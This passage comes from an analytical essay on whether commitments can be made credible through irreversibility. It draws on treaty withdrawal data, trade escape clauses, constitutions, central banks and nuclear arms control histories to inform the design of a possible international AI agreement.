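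An agreement between AI agents has to bind their owners, who could otherwise step in when it becomes inconvenient. The games mostly leave this out because their agents have no such owners. A score of zero for non-payment deterred agents that were trying to maximise points, but it would not deter a company that could ignore the score and start a new agent. Either the penalty for backing out has to fall on the company or government that owns the agent, or the owner has to give up the power to change the agent.

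Providers replace models quickly even when nobody is trying to escape a promise. Cobben and colleagues wanted to repeat their tests to see whether the models' choices were stable, but the providers had already withdrawn two of the 15.

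## Statistical studies of treaties, trade deals and constitutions

Governments have signed thousands of treaties, and some are much harder to leave than others. If irreversibility makes promises credible, states should comply better with treaties that are hard to leave. If too much irreversibility discourages states from joining, those treaties should have fewer members. Researchers have looked for both patterns, but they cannot assign exit terms to states as they would in an experiment.

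### How often states leave

*Flexibility in International Agreements*, by the legal scholar Helfer, summarises a count he published in 2005 of withdrawals from multilateral treaties registered with the United Nations. Between 1945 and 2004, states ratified these treaties about 32,000 times and withdrew from them 1,546 times. Of the 5,416 treaties, 191 (3.5%) lost at least one member, with an average of about eight withdrawals each.

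Most exit clauses let a state leave a treaty by sending a short letter and waiting, without giving a reason. States seldom do so, which is some evidence that a treaty can retain its members without a high legal barrier to leaving. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a state can also break a treaty without leaving it, and many treaties require little that a state would want to escape. Helfer also left out departures from treaties that have no exit clause, so his count cannot show whether a ban on leaving keeps members in.

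Withdrawal also does not always mean that cooperation has failed. When states ratify a revised labour convention, they may automatically leave the old one. The United States left the International Labour Organization in the 1970s and UNESCO in the 1980s to press them to change, and later rejoined both.

Legal bans on withdrawal have not stopped determined governments. The Soviet Union and its allies walked out of the World Health Organization in the 1950s, though its constitution gave them no right to, and returned some years later. North Korea tried to leave the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which has no exit clause either.

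A state that lawfully withdraws from a treaty can still face a penalty that the treaty doesn't specify. Schmidt's *Damaged Relations* uses data on all treaties registered with the United Nations and finds that after a state withdraws from a treaty, the other members ratify fewer agreements with it. Schmidt attributes this to the members' own experience of the withdrawal, since governments that only hear of it react much less uniformly than a general loss of reputation would imply. If that is right, a state that abandons an AI agreement with one rival may lose little elsewhere, but leaving an agreement with many members would damage its relations with all of them.

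### What negotiators write into exit clauses

Koremenos and Nau's *Exit, No Exit* (2010) studied a random sample of 142 treaties, most of them between two states. Helfer reports that 60% had an exit clause. Human rights agreements almost always had one, but more than half of the security agreements did not.

Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which Finke quotes, a party to a treaty without an exit clause normally cannot withdraw on its own unless the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw. But all the parties can end any treaty at any time by consent. This legal default is close to the arrangement that earlier sections favoured for AI, in which one party can't easily leave but all of them can stop together, except that the default includes no way to make the rule effective.

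Treaties with exit clauses usually require twelve or six months' notice. Koremenos and Nau found longer notice periods in treaties whose members are tempted to cheat while others comply, as in the hold-or-race game. Some clauses also set a waiting period, a minimum time before a party may withdraw. These periods were longer where the main worry was time inconsistency, a government's own later temptation to reverse its policy. Negotiators thus seem to believe that slowing exit helps with both problems, but the finding does not show that it does.

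Finke proposes a four-month notice period for an AI agreement, which is shorter than most of those in the 86 agreements that Koremenos and Nau analysed (28th percentile). Their results suggest that negotiators would normally ask for a longer period, given how strong the temptation to race could be. But Finke was allowing for the emergency in the earlier model, and few of the 86 agreements are likely to have faced an emergency that moved so fast.

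Many investment treaties are stricter and continue to protect existing investments for ten, fifteen or twenty years after a state withdraws. The state can leave quickly, but it still has obligations to investors who relied on its promise. An AI agreement could similarly let a party withdraw from future limits but require it to keep admitting inspectors to its existing data centres for some years.

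### Whether strict terms put states off

In *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement signature preferences*, Peacock, Morin and Tremblay-Auger (2020) analysed 619 environmental agreements, mainly over the years 2004 to 2014, and found that states were more likely to sign those with relatively long notice periods. This is the opposite of what we would expect if harder exit deterred states from joining. One explanation is that a long notice period also slows other states' exit, which benefits a government that intends to stay and gives up little itself.

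This is evidence for exit costs, but only for fairly low ones. Few of the agreements had long waiting periods, and Peacock and colleagues note that waiting 24 months is little more burdensome for a state than waiting 12. They also found that states prefer the kinds of withdrawal clause they have signed before, and they attribute this to expert advisers' preference for the familiar. If they are right, states choose some exit clauses more out of habit than calculation.

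Making a treaty permanent may delay it more often than it prevents it. Fearon predicted that states would bargain harder over terms that will last. *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?* (2014) tested this on a random sample of agreements and found that those without a fixed end date took twice as long to negotiate. Harder disputes might lead to both long talks and open-ended treaties, so the missing end date may not explain all of the difference. Even so, negotiators who want an AI agreement quickly have a reason to start with a fixed term.

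### The selection problem

All these comparisons share a difficulty. States choose which treaties to join, and they write the terms themselves.

Suppose that 100 states could join a treaty to hold back a technology, and that 40 of them would hold back anyway. If the treaty has no penalty for leaving, only those 40 sign. All of them comply, but the treaty changes nothing. If it has a penalty, the same 40 sign along with 30 that would otherwise have raced to develop the technology, and 6 of those 30 later break the treaty. Compliance is then 64 out of 70, or 91%, but 24 more states hold back than would have without the treaty. A researcher who compared only compliance rates would wrongly recommend the version without a penalty.

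Downs, Rocke and Barsoom argued in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996) that most treaties are shallow, meaning that they ask states to do little they would not have done anyway. Deeper treaties, they argued, create a stronger temptation to cheat and so need a harsher penalty. They were responding to scholars who had observed that states obey most treaties with hardly any enforcement, and had concluded that enforcement matters little.

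Selection can also make strict terms look worse than they are. If negotiators demand long notice periods where they expect cheating, as Koremenos and Nau's results suggest, then cheating may be more common under treaties with long notice periods even if the notice periods reduce it.

Estimates of a treaty's effect can depend heavily on how researchers correct for differences between governments that sign and those that don't, as a dispute over the International Monetary Fund shows. Members that accept Article VIII of the Fund's charter promise not to restrict payments for ordinary trade. Beth Simmons found in 2000 that they mostly kept this promise and were less likely than other members to impose restrictions. In *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (2005), Jana von Stein objected that the Fund encouraged governments to remove their restrictions before they signed. When she used a statistical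 model that allows for unobserved differences between signatories and non-signatories, most of the apparent effect disappeared. Simmons and Daniel Hopkins replied the same year by matching signatories with non-signatories that had looked similar beforehand, and found that signing still made a difference. Neither method can settle the matter alone, because matching removes only the differences researchers have measured and von Stein's model relies on assumptions about the rest.

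### Escape clauses and trade

In models of escape clauses, states promise more if they can get temporary relief. Kucik and Reinhardt (2008) tested this prediction on the World Trade Organization (WTO) and its predecessor in *Does Flexibility Promote Cooperation?*, and tried to correct for selection.

The escape mechanism they studied was antidumping, which lets a government put an extra duty on imports that foreign firms sell at unfairly low prices. Governments have wide discretion over what counts as unfair, so they can use antidumping duties to relieve pressure from their own industries. WTO members opened more than 2,900 antidumping investigations between 1995 and 2006, and they relied on antidumping far more than on the formal escape clause.

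Every WTO member may use antidumping, but only states with their own legal mechanism for it can do so in practice. Kucik and Reinhardt could therefore compare states that were able to use the flexibility with states that were not, under the same treaty. A simple comparison would have been misleading, because states also adopt such mechanisms when they join the WTO. Membership and antidumping laws would then be correlated even if the laws never persuaded any state to join. Kucik and Reinhardt confirmed that joining leads states to adopt these mechanisms, and they modelled both this effect and the process by which states become members.

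After the correction, states with a working mechanism were significantly more likely to join the WTO. They also accepted tighter limits on their tariffs and charged lower tariffs in practice. The last result matters because a tariff limit may be too high to constrain a state. *How States Ration Flexibility* (2011) notes that most WTO members could raise their duties considerably without breaking their promises, and some could more than double their protection overnight.

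The main remaining doubt is whether the correction removed enough. A government with capable officials and a commitment to open markets might adopt an antidumping law, join the WTO and cut tariffs for the same underlying reasons. Domestic industries may also influence both sides of the comparison. Kucik, in *The Political Economy of Designing International Trade Institutions*, used data on 330 trade agreements and found that a country's mix of industries strongly predicts the design of its agreements. Antidumping was also legally open to all members, so the study compares states that could use an escape clause in practice with states that could not, rather than treaties with and without one.

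Ketterer (2015), in *Antidumping Use and Its Effect on Trade Liberalization*, looked for the same effect among products instead of countries. In the Uruguay Round, the trade negotiations that created the WTO, the European Union cut its maximum tariffs by an average of 3.6 percentage points on products it had already investigated for dumping and by 2.7 points on others. Steel may explain part of this gap, because it accounted for 68 of the 257 investigated products and the EU almost abolished its steel tariffs. But a significant difference remained when Ketterer controlled for other influences and tested whether the expected cuts had caused the investigations.

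The effect may not extend to poorer countries. Ketterer reports that Moore and Zanardi (2009) studied 23 developing countries and found no sign that antidumping led to freer trade. In some of them, antidumping may have hindered it. Their data covered whole industries, which could hide an effect on individual products. Another possible explanation is that the safety valve works only where strong domestic interests would otherwise block a deal.

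In *The politics of trade agreement design*, Baccini, Dür and Elsig (2015) studied 587 agreements signed outside the WTO between 1945 and 2009 and found that deeper agreements tend to be more flexible. The more flexible agreements also put more conditions on using that flexibility, such as a time limit on emergency duties. They did not test whether depth causes flexibility or the reverse. Escape clauses may make governments willing to promise more, or ambitious promises may alarm domestic industries, which then demand escape clauses. Either way, the most demanding agreements are not the most rigid, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that more irreversibility is always better.

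It is less clear what keeps states from abusing escape clauses. In Rosendorff and Milner's model, governments face a penalty for using them. Helfer cites research by Krzysztof Pelc finding that compensation and retaliation came to play only a trivial role in the postwar trade regime. Instead, governments had to show that their circumstances met stated criteria, and other governments could challenge them before a tribunal. An AI agreement could use this kind of review only if someone trusted by all sides could examine the evidence for an emergency.

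Governments' use of emergency clauses in human rights treaties suggests that domestic politics also matters. Helfer describes two studies of governments that suspended rights during an emergency. Stable democracies with strong courts were the most likely to suspend rights formally, and there was no evidence that they then committed more violations. Autocracies did commit more violations, including of rights that the treaties never allow a government to suspend.

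### Constitutions that bend

Constitutions allow a test over a longer period, because some are more than a century old. They usually entrench their rules, meaning they make them harder to change than ordinary laws, for instance by requiring a two-thirds majority. If entrenchment made rules last, rigid constitutions should outlive flexible ones.

By contrast, Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton (2009) found in *The Endurance of National Constitutions* that constitutions that were easier to amend tended to last longer, after allowing for wars, coups and other shocks. Their data covered national constitutions since 1789, which had an estimated life expectancy of only 19 years. They argue that a country whose needs change will replace its constitution if it can't amend it. The United States is the famous exception, with a very old constitution that is very hard to amend, though its courts have changed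 what the text means in practice.

Two of them later pointed out a weakness in their measure of rigidity. In *Does the Constitutional Amendment Rule Matter at All?* (2015), Ginsburg and Melton found that a country's past habit of amending its constitution predicts future amendments better than its formal rules do. A two-thirds requirement that is a serious obstacle in one country may be a formality in another where a single party holds every seat. Researchers could make the same mistake if they judge how hard a treaty is to leave from its text alone.

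A constitution can also last indefinitely while everyone ignores it, so a long life does not show that it is credible. But the finding is relevant to an AI agreement, which will need frequent changes as the technology improves. Making such an agreement easier to amend would not make it easier to abandon, as long as amendments need the other parties' consent.

### The English crown's debts

The best-known historical case for credible self-binding comes from seventeenth-century England, where kings could not borrow cheaply because nobody could make them repay. They extracted forced loans and repaid late, and in 1672 Charles II stopped payment on much of his debt. In *Constitutions and Commitment* (1989), Douglass North and Barry Weingast argued that the Glorious Revolution of 1688 solved this problem. Parliament took control of taxation and borrowing, and the crown lost much of its power over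 the judges. A king who wanted to default now needed the agreement of Parliament, where lenders and other property owners had a strong voice.

The government's debt then rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697, mostly to pay for war with France. Interest on new loans fell from 14% in 1693 to 3% by the late 1730s.

In *Institutional Reforms, Financial Development and Sovereign Debt* (2006), Nathan Sussman and Yishay Yafeh challenged this reading of the interest rates. They found that rates stayed high and volatile for about four decades after the Revolution, rose and fell with wars, and moved together with Dutch rates. Britain did not borrow more cheaply than some European states that protected property less well. If lenders did come to trust the new arrangements, they took a generation to do so, and an AI agreement might have only months to win trust.

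The case is a poor example of irreversibility because Parliament could have repudiated the debt by an ordinary vote. To the extent that the commitment worked, it did so because those who could undo it did not want to. David Stasavage has argued that lenders were more confident when the Whigs, who had closer ties to them, were in power. If only one institution can change a rule, the rule's reliability depends on the interests of whoever controls that institution.

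### Independent central banks

Governments have used the same method against the inflation problem that Kydland and Prescott described, by giving control of interest rates to a central bank whose governor they cannot easily dismiss or instruct. In most countries the legislature can change the bank's powers by passing a law, so this commitment is also reversible.

Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers (1993) compared 16 rich countries and found that those with more independent central banks had lower inflation and no worse growth. Adam Posen soon raised the selection problem, arguing that where the financial industry strongly opposes inflation, it secures both an independent bank and low inflation, so the law granting independence may contribute little. Later research has mostly upheld a link. Jeroen Klomp and Jakob de Haan (2010) pooled 59 studies and found that independence still went with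 lower inflation after they corrected for researchers' tendency to publish the more favourable results. Ana Carolina Garriga and Cesar Rodriguez (2020) found the same association in 118 developing countries between 1980 and 2013.

*When Does Policy Reform Work?* (2008), by Daron Acemoglu and colleagues, compares each country before and after reform. This deals with part of Posen's objection, because a country's lasting dislike of inflation is the same in both periods. Reforms that made central banks more independent reduced inflation most in countries with moderate checks on their leaders. They had less effect where checks were already strong, because there was little left to fix, and where checks were weak, because leaders could disregard the reforms. However, a country may reform its central bank because it has become more determined to fight inflation, and this method cannot separate the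 effect of that change from the effect of the reform.

Turkey is a recent example of how a leader can do that. President Erdoğan, who wanted low interest rates, replaced three central bank governors between 2019 and 2021. Annual inflation rose from 16% in March 2021 to 85% in October 2022. Higher world energy prices caused some of the increase, but the bank also cut interest rates while inflation was climbing. An agency that enforces limits on AI could fail in the same way, because a government unwilling to repeal the limits might still replace the agency's head.

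## Histories of arms control agreements that were meant to last

Nuclear arms control is the closest precedent for an AI agreement between rival powers, and its negotiators have long argued about irreversibility. In 2000, the members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in which most countries promise never to acquire nuclear weapons, adopted irreversibility as a principle of disarmament. Rodgers and Williams (2023) argue in *The Irreversibility Paradox* that this principle conflicts with governments' desire for a hedge, the ability to rearm if the world becomes more dangerous. A state that destroys its weapons and the means of making them reassures its rival but loses that hedge. States that are unsure about the future therefore want a way out, and their legislatures may reject an agreement without one. Rodgers and Williams looked at six agreements and concluded that the more flexible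 ones lasted longer.

### The right to leave

Most modern arms control treaties have a similar withdrawal clause. A party may leave if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests. It must give notice, usually three or six months, and most versions also require it to say what the events were. Since each party judges for itself whether the events are extraordinary, the clause does little more than delay withdrawal and require an explanation.

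The United States first used the clause to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, which limited American and Soviet defences against long-range missiles. In its notice of December 2001, it cited other states and terrorist groups seeking weapons of mass destruction, the kind of outside emergency the earlier model allowed for. It did not accuse Russia of cheating. Leaving did the United States little harm. Russia called the decision a mistake and abandoned START II, a treaty on multiple-warhead missiles that had not yet taken effect.

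North Korea showed how a state can get around a notice period. It announced in March 1993 that it would leave the NPT, then suspended its withdrawal one day before the three-month notice period ended. In January 2003 it declared that it was leaving immediately, on the grounds that only one day of notice remained. Finke notes that many other members do not recognise the withdrawal. North Korea nevertheless tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

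The Vienna Convention generally bars a state from unilaterally leaving a treaty that has no exit clause, but it allows exceptions. One party to a bilateral treaty may end it if the other seriously breaches it. A party may also invoke a fundamental change of circumstances, but only if nobody foresaw the change, the old circumstances were an essential basis for its consent, and the change radically transforms its remaining obligations. Courts interpret this exception narrowly. In 1997, the International Court of Justice refused to let Hungary use it to end a treaty with Czechoslovakia about dams on the Danube, even though communism had collapsed in both countries and Czechoslovakia had ceased to exist.

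Finke suggests that an AI treaty might meet the test if a country outside it gained a realistic chance of overtaking the members. But negotiators who had discussed that danger could hardly claim later that they had not foreseen it. An AI treaty without an exit clause could therefore keep a law-abiding member bound during the emergency it feared most, while a less scrupulous one left anyway.

### Missiles that could be built again

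The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 is a clear example of two rivals destroying weapons they had promised to give up. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to eliminate all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and had destroyed 2,692 of them by mid-1991. Each country's inspectors visited the other's missile sites and continuously monitored one of its missile plants from outside. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev had also tied their reputations to the treaty, so abandoning it would have hurt either leader politically.

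Both countries could still make the missiles after destroying them. The treaty let them keep the nuclear warheads and did not restrict similar missiles launched from ships and aircraft, so both still had designs, engineers and factories they could use for a new ground-launched missile. The ban was permanent, but the inspections ended in 2001, ten years after they finished destroying the missiles.

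According to the United States, Russia began testing a banned cruise missile as early as 2008. Russia in turn accused the United States of building missile-defence sites whose launchers could also fire Tomahawk cruise missiles. The treaty's commission for such disputes did not resolve them, and the United States withdrew in August 2019. A whole class of weapons had been destroyed under the treaty, but sixteen days after withdrawing, the United States tested a ground-launched cruise missile that flew more than 500 kilometres. American engineers had begun preparatory research before the treaty ended, and deploying such missiles in numbers takes much longer than reaching a first test.

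Rodgers and Williams blame the INF Treaty's end on a changing world and Russian ambitions, and think its design was sound. One change was that other countries, above all China, had built up missiles of the banned kind. By 2007, Russia and the United States were jointly calling for other states to give them up. The treaty's design probably mattered too. A longer inspection period might not have caught a new missile at a test range, but it would have given each side more chances to check its suspicions. A ban on compute would have the same weakness as the treaty if it required destroying today's chips but not the factories that make them.

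### Plutonium that could be dug up

The Plutonium Management and Disposition Agreement was meant to make disarmament permanent by getting rid of weapons plutonium. The United States and Russia signed it in 2000, and a revised version took effect in 2011. Each country promised to dispose of 34 metric tons of weapons-grade plutonium, and the combined 68 tons was enough for about 17,000 weapons. Both were to mix the plutonium with uranium, make it into reactor fuel and burn it in power stations. This would change the plutonium's composition and leave it inside intensely radioactive spent fuel, so recovering it for weapons would be slow and dangerous.

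Russia opened its fuel plant in 2014. The American plant ran far over budget, and in 2016 the Obama administration proposed cancelling it in favour of a cheaper method called "dilute and dispose". Workers would mix the plutonium with other materials and bury it deep underground. Russia objected that the United States could later dig up the plutonium and separate it again. President Putin said the method preserved a "return potential".

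Russia's objection had some merit, because diluted plutonium keeps its weapons-grade composition and the agreement required both countries to consent to a new disposal method. But recovering the buried material would be expensive and hard to hide, and a country that wanted more warheads could more easily use the large stocks of plutonium that both kept outside the agreement. Russia's method also raised a concern, because the reactors Russia planned to use can produce weapons-grade plutonium. The agreement included rules to stop Russia from operating them that way.

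When Putin suspended the plutonium disposition agreement in October 2016, he said Russia would revive it only if the United States lifted its sanctions, paid compensation for them and reduced its forces in the countries that had joined NATO since 2000. None of these conditions concerned how to dispose of plutonium, so the dispute over whether the American disposal method was reversible was at most one of his reasons. Russia formally abandoned the agreement in 2025.

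Disposal would have been irreversible, but it was not due to begin until 2018 and so never happened. Until then the parties had only promised to do it, and that promise was as easy to break as any other. Rodgers and Williams also draw a more practical lesson from the American project, which failed through mismanagement and rising costs even though engineers knew how to make the fuel and other countries were already using it. An AI agreement that relied on destroying or converting data centres over several years could break down for equally ordinary reasons, and a partner that wanted to leave could use the delay as an excuse.

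### A treaty with an end date

New START, which took effect in February 2011, was much more flexible. It limited the United States and Russia each to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and let them choose their own mix of forces. A bomber counted as one warhead, though it can carry 16 to 20. The treaty ran for ten years and allowed one extension of up to five years.

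Verification was the most demanding part of New START. By 2023, the United States and Russia had carried out more than 300 inspections and exchanged more than 24,000 notifications. The treaty required less of them to make the reductions permanent. They put many of the warheads they removed into storage, and they could reverse some of the changes they had made to missiles and bombers. *The Aftermath*, by the Federation of American Scientists, estimates how many warheads each country could add to its deployed forces without the treaty.

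| Forces | Possible increase in warheads | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| American bombers | up to 800 | days or weeks for weapons stored at the bases |
| American submarines | about 400 to 500 in practice | many months |
| American land-based missiles | up to 400 | up to several years |
| Russian bombers | hundreds | relatively quick |
| Russian submarines | about 200 to 300 | no estimate |
| Russian land-based missiles | about 400 | no estimate |

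Both arsenals could nearly double if each side loaded everything it could, although the federation thinks this highly unlikely.

New START's inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020, while its limits were still in force. In August 2022, Russia refused to let inspections resume. Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty in February 2023 and demanded that the United States stop supporting Ukraine. Both countries then stopped sharing data. The State Department still judged that Russia did not go far above the limits, though it may have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number for part of 2024.

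Because the parties had already used New START's extension in 2021, they needed a new agreement to keep its limits beyond February 2026. In September 2025, Putin offered to observe the limits for another year if the United States did the same, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Proposes One-Year New START Extension*. President Trump said it sounded like a good idea, but his government never formally replied. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026) describes reported talks on an informal six-month understanding, which the Kremlin confirmed and American officials did not. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

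Trump called New START a badly negotiated deal that Russia was grossly violating and said he wanted a better one. Secretary of State Marco Rubio argued that critics of the decision were ignoring Russia's failure to implement the treaty since 2023, according to the National Institute for Public Policy (2026). American officials also objected that the treaty covered neither Russia's shorter-range nuclear weapons nor China's growing arsenal.

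Six days after the expiry, Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, said that his country would keep to the limits as long as the United States did. This conditional commitment has no inspections and almost no penalty for ending it, and Lavikainen (2026), in *Expiration of New START*, advised treating the original offer with suspicion. According to TWZ's *USAF Ready To Make All B-52s Nuclear-Capable, Load ICBMs With Multiple Warheads*, the US Air Force said that it was ready to put more warheads on its land-based missiles and restore nuclear weapons to all its B-52 bombers if ordered. Semafor's *US weighs expanding its nuclear weapons arsenal* (2026) reported that the US Navy had already begun loading more missiles onto some submarines.

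Even so, Gennady Gatilov, Russia's ambassador to the UN in Geneva, acknowledged in July that Washington was not yet talking about directly increasing its warheads. He complained, in Mamrov (2026), *Гатилов*, that Washington stood ready to use its "return potential", the phrase Putin had used about buried plutonium. Two senior American officials who previewed a review of nuclear forces in August did not say whether the deployed strategic force would grow. Liang (2026), in *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push*, adds that Congress had already paid for reopening submarine missile tubes that the Navy had closed under the treaty.

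Diplomacy has not produced new limits to replace the old ones. At a summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump, Putin and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed to hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) points out that their statement set out no steps to limit arsenals. Putin said the statement would not force countries to comply, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Kommersant's *Рябков* (2026) reports that the next day his deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, saw no grounds for expecting formal arms control talks.

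New START supports the case for flexibility in one respect, because restraint continued after inspections stopped and then after the treaty ended. But the treaty's end date also let its limits lapse without either government having to justify leaving. Finke recommends a five-year term for an AI agreement, with a two-year extension if the parties cannot agree on what comes next. An agreement on that schedule could lapse in the same way if relations were bad in the fifth year.

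### When only one side's step is irreversible

In these agreements, both sides gave up similar things, whereas Ukraine gave up nuclear weapons in return for promises that Russia could break whenever it chose.

When the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, about 1,900 strategic warheads were on Ukrainian territory. In January 1994, Ukraine agreed with Russia and the United States to send them to Russia for dismantling. Ukraine would receive fuel for its nuclear power stations, and the United States would help pay to destroy the missiles and their silos. In the Budapest Memorandum that December, Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect Ukraine's independence and borders and not to use force against it. The last warheads left in 1996.

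The memorandum set no penalty for breaking these promises. If someone attacked Ukraine or threatened it with nuclear weapons, the signatories would seek help from the UN Security Council, where Russia has a veto. In other disputes they only had to consult one another. American negotiators insisted on calling the promises "assurances", because they used "guarantees" for commitments to defend an ally by force.

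Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and refused to attend the consultations that Ukraine requested under the Budapest Memorandum. Putin suggested that the overthrow of Ukraine's president had created a new state, with which Russia had signed nothing. Russia launched a full-scale invasion in 2022. Western countries imposed sanctions on Russia and sent weapons to Ukraine, so breaking its promise to respect Ukraine's borders has harmed Russia a great deal. However, the memorandum did not require most of this response, and a penalty is a poor deterrent if nobody announces it in advance. Russian leaders may not have expected the response to be so strong.

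It is not clear how much Ukraine gave up. Moscow controlled the launch codes, and electronic locks protected the weapons, so on one view Ukraine never had a usable arsenal. But Ukraine physically possessed the missiles and had a large missile industry, including a factory that had built some of the most powerful Soviet ones. The historian Mariana Budjeryn argues in *Inheriting the Bomb* (2022) that Ukraine could have gained independent control with time, but that doing so would have been very expensive and politically damaging. It had no plants for making warheads or maintaining them over the long term, and it would have risked isolation by both Russia and the West.

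Experts disagreed about whether Ukraine should try to keep the nuclear weapons it inherited from the Soviet Union. The political scientist John Mearsheimer argued in 1993 that it should, because it could not rely on Russian promises or Western protection. Steven Miller replied that keeping them would make Ukraine less secure by damaging its relations with Russia and the West. Mearsheimer was right to distrust Russia's promises, but we cannot know whether Russia would have let Ukraine take control of the weapons. As in Fearon's model of preventive war, Russia would have had reason to act before Ukraine could use them.

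The exchange of warheads for reactor fuel did work. Ukraine sent the first warheads in batches while Russia delivered the fuel, much as Schelling advised his two donors to pay in instalments. Instalments cannot protect a promise of peace, because that promise must hold for decades after the last warhead is gone. A country that dismantled its AI data centres for money could arrange to be paid in instalments, but if it dismantled them in return for a stronger rival's promise never to coerce it, it would be in Ukraine's position.

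The Iran nuclear deal of 2015 was also lopsided, but Iran kept a way to retaliate. Iran removed the core of a reactor and filled it with concrete, shipped most of its enriched uranium abroad and accepted intrusive inspections. American officials estimated that it would now need about a year to produce enough material for a bomb, up from two or three months. In return it got relief from sanctions, which an American president could reimpose with a signature, as Trump did in 2018.

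Iran still had centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, and in 2019 it began to exceed the deal's limits, eventually by a wide margin. The centrifuges let Iran respond to a broken promise, but they were also why many American and Israeli politicians had never trusted the deal. Benjamin Netanyahu had demanded that Iran keep none. Iran's leverage did not restore the agreement. *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* (Croucher, 2026) describes the two countries as being in a frozen war of rival blockades by November 2026.

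### Did the flexible agreements last longer?

The other two cases that Rodgers and Williams studied had even less to make countries keep their commitments. The Biological Weapons Convention bans biological weapons but has no system for checking that members comply. In the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991, George H. W. Bush and Gorbachev each announced, without a treaty, that they would withdraw or eliminate many of their shorter-range nuclear weapons. There were no inspections and no penalty for going back on these pledges.

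| Agreement | What was physically hard to undo | Legal barrier to leaving | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention | Little, since laboratories can make new stocks | Three months' notice | In force since 1975, with serious violations |
| INF Treaty | Destruction of 2,692 missiles | Six months' notice | Ended after 31 years |
| Presidential Nuclear Initiatives | Elimination of some weapons | None | Largely observed at first, but Russia later departed from them |
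| Plutonium agreement | Burning plutonium in reactors, which never began | Binding, but Russia suspended it by decree | Suspended after five years |
| New START | Removal of some launchers | Three months' notice, and a fixed term | Expired after 15 years, the last three under suspension |
| Iran deal | Concrete in a reactor core, uranium sent abroad | None | The United States left after less than three years |

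The evidence does not fit the conclusion very well. The biological convention is flexible and has lasted longest, but the INF Treaty, under which large numbers of missiles were destroyed, lasted about twice as long as New START. The Iran deal had no legal barrier to leaving and collapsed first. Rodgers and Williams chose the cases for their variety and describe the study as a first cut, so they don't claim to have isolated the effect of flexibility. They suggest that later research compare agreements between the same parties.

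The withdrawal clause is also a weak explanation, because treaties that lasted and treaties that failed both had one. Rodgers and Williams call the INF Treaty a prime example of irreversible arms control, but they also count its withdrawal clause as evidence for flexibility. Both descriptions are accurate, because the parties irreversibly destroyed missiles under an agreement they could leave on six months' notice. The treaty might have lasted just as long with a stricter clause, or the parties might never have signed it. Senator Sam Nunn, who chaired the Armed Services Committee, urged Reagan to insist on the right to withdraw because he feared the Soviet advantage in tanks. His position is good evidence that some exit right helps win domestic support, which is a narrower claim than saying that flexible agreements last longer.

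As with constitutions, how long an arms control treaty lasts is a poor measure of its success. The Soviet Union ran a large secret biological weapons programme throughout its membership of the Biological Weapons Convention, as Boris Yeltsin, then Russia's president, admitted in 1992. No member has used the convention's withdrawal clause. A government that can cheat without much risk of detection has no reason to leave, so an agreement without inspections can look more durable than one that exposes violations. The United States, by contrast, openly left the INF Treaty after concluding that Russia was cheating. The convention has outlasted the INF Treaty, although it may have restrained the Soviet Union less.

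A different selection of cases could have supported the opposite conclusion. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, requires its 193 members to destroy their stockpiles under inspection. They finished destroying their declared stockpiles in 2023. Syria used chemical weapons after joining, so this strict agreement has not secured full compliance either, but it has lasted. Strict physical requirements can evidently coexist with an easy legal exit, since this convention too lets members withdraw at short notice.

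States may also accept irreversible steps mainly when they no longer want what they are giving up. Pavel Podvig, an expert on Russian nuclear forces whom Rodgers and Williams interviewed, says limits on weapons plutonium succeeded because neither country needed to produce more. If he is right, irreversibility was partly a result of the low temptation to rearm, and we can't credit it with keeping the peace. But governments and companies want more compute for frontier AI every year, so they will probably resist destroying it much more strongly than the nuclear powers resisted disposing of surplus plutonium.

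## Deterrence: threats that cannot be called back

A state that breaks an arms control treaty usually expects to gain by it, while one that has threatened nuclear retaliation may have nothing to gain by following through. If the threat fails and an enemy destroys its cities, firing back will not restore them and may bring more missiles. An enemy that sees this may conclude that the state would never retaliate.

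A threat is harder to believe when it protects an ally. French president Charles de Gaulle questioned whether the United States would really trade New York for Paris (Schwartz and Horowitz, *Out of the Loop*, 2025). Ordinary exit costs don't help much here, because a president who expects to lose New York is unlikely to start a nuclear war to protect a reputation for keeping promises. Cold War strategists therefore looked for ways to reduce the president's control over the decision.

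### Troops who would be caught in the attack

Schelling's example was the Western garrison in Berlin, deep inside East Germany. About 7,000 American soldiers could not have held the city against the Soviet army, but Schelling thought that if they died there, no American government could then fail to respond. A president could order the troops home in peacetime, but not in the hours after an attack, when the temptation to stay out of the war would be strongest.

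Dan Reiter and Paul Poast argued in *The Truth About Tripwires* (2021) that small forces often fail to deter, because an attacker can seize what it wants before reinforcements arrive and because a few deaths don't oblige a government to fight. After a bomb killed 241 American servicemen in Beirut in 1983, for example, the United States withdrew its force within months. If Reiter and Poast are right, soldiers deter mainly when there are enough of them to affect the battle.

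### Risks that neither side fully controls

Schelling also proposed the "threat that leaves something to chance". Two climbers are roped together, and one wants something from the other. He can't credibly threaten to jump, since both would die. But he can move closer to the edge, where he might slip, and his partner may give in before that happens.

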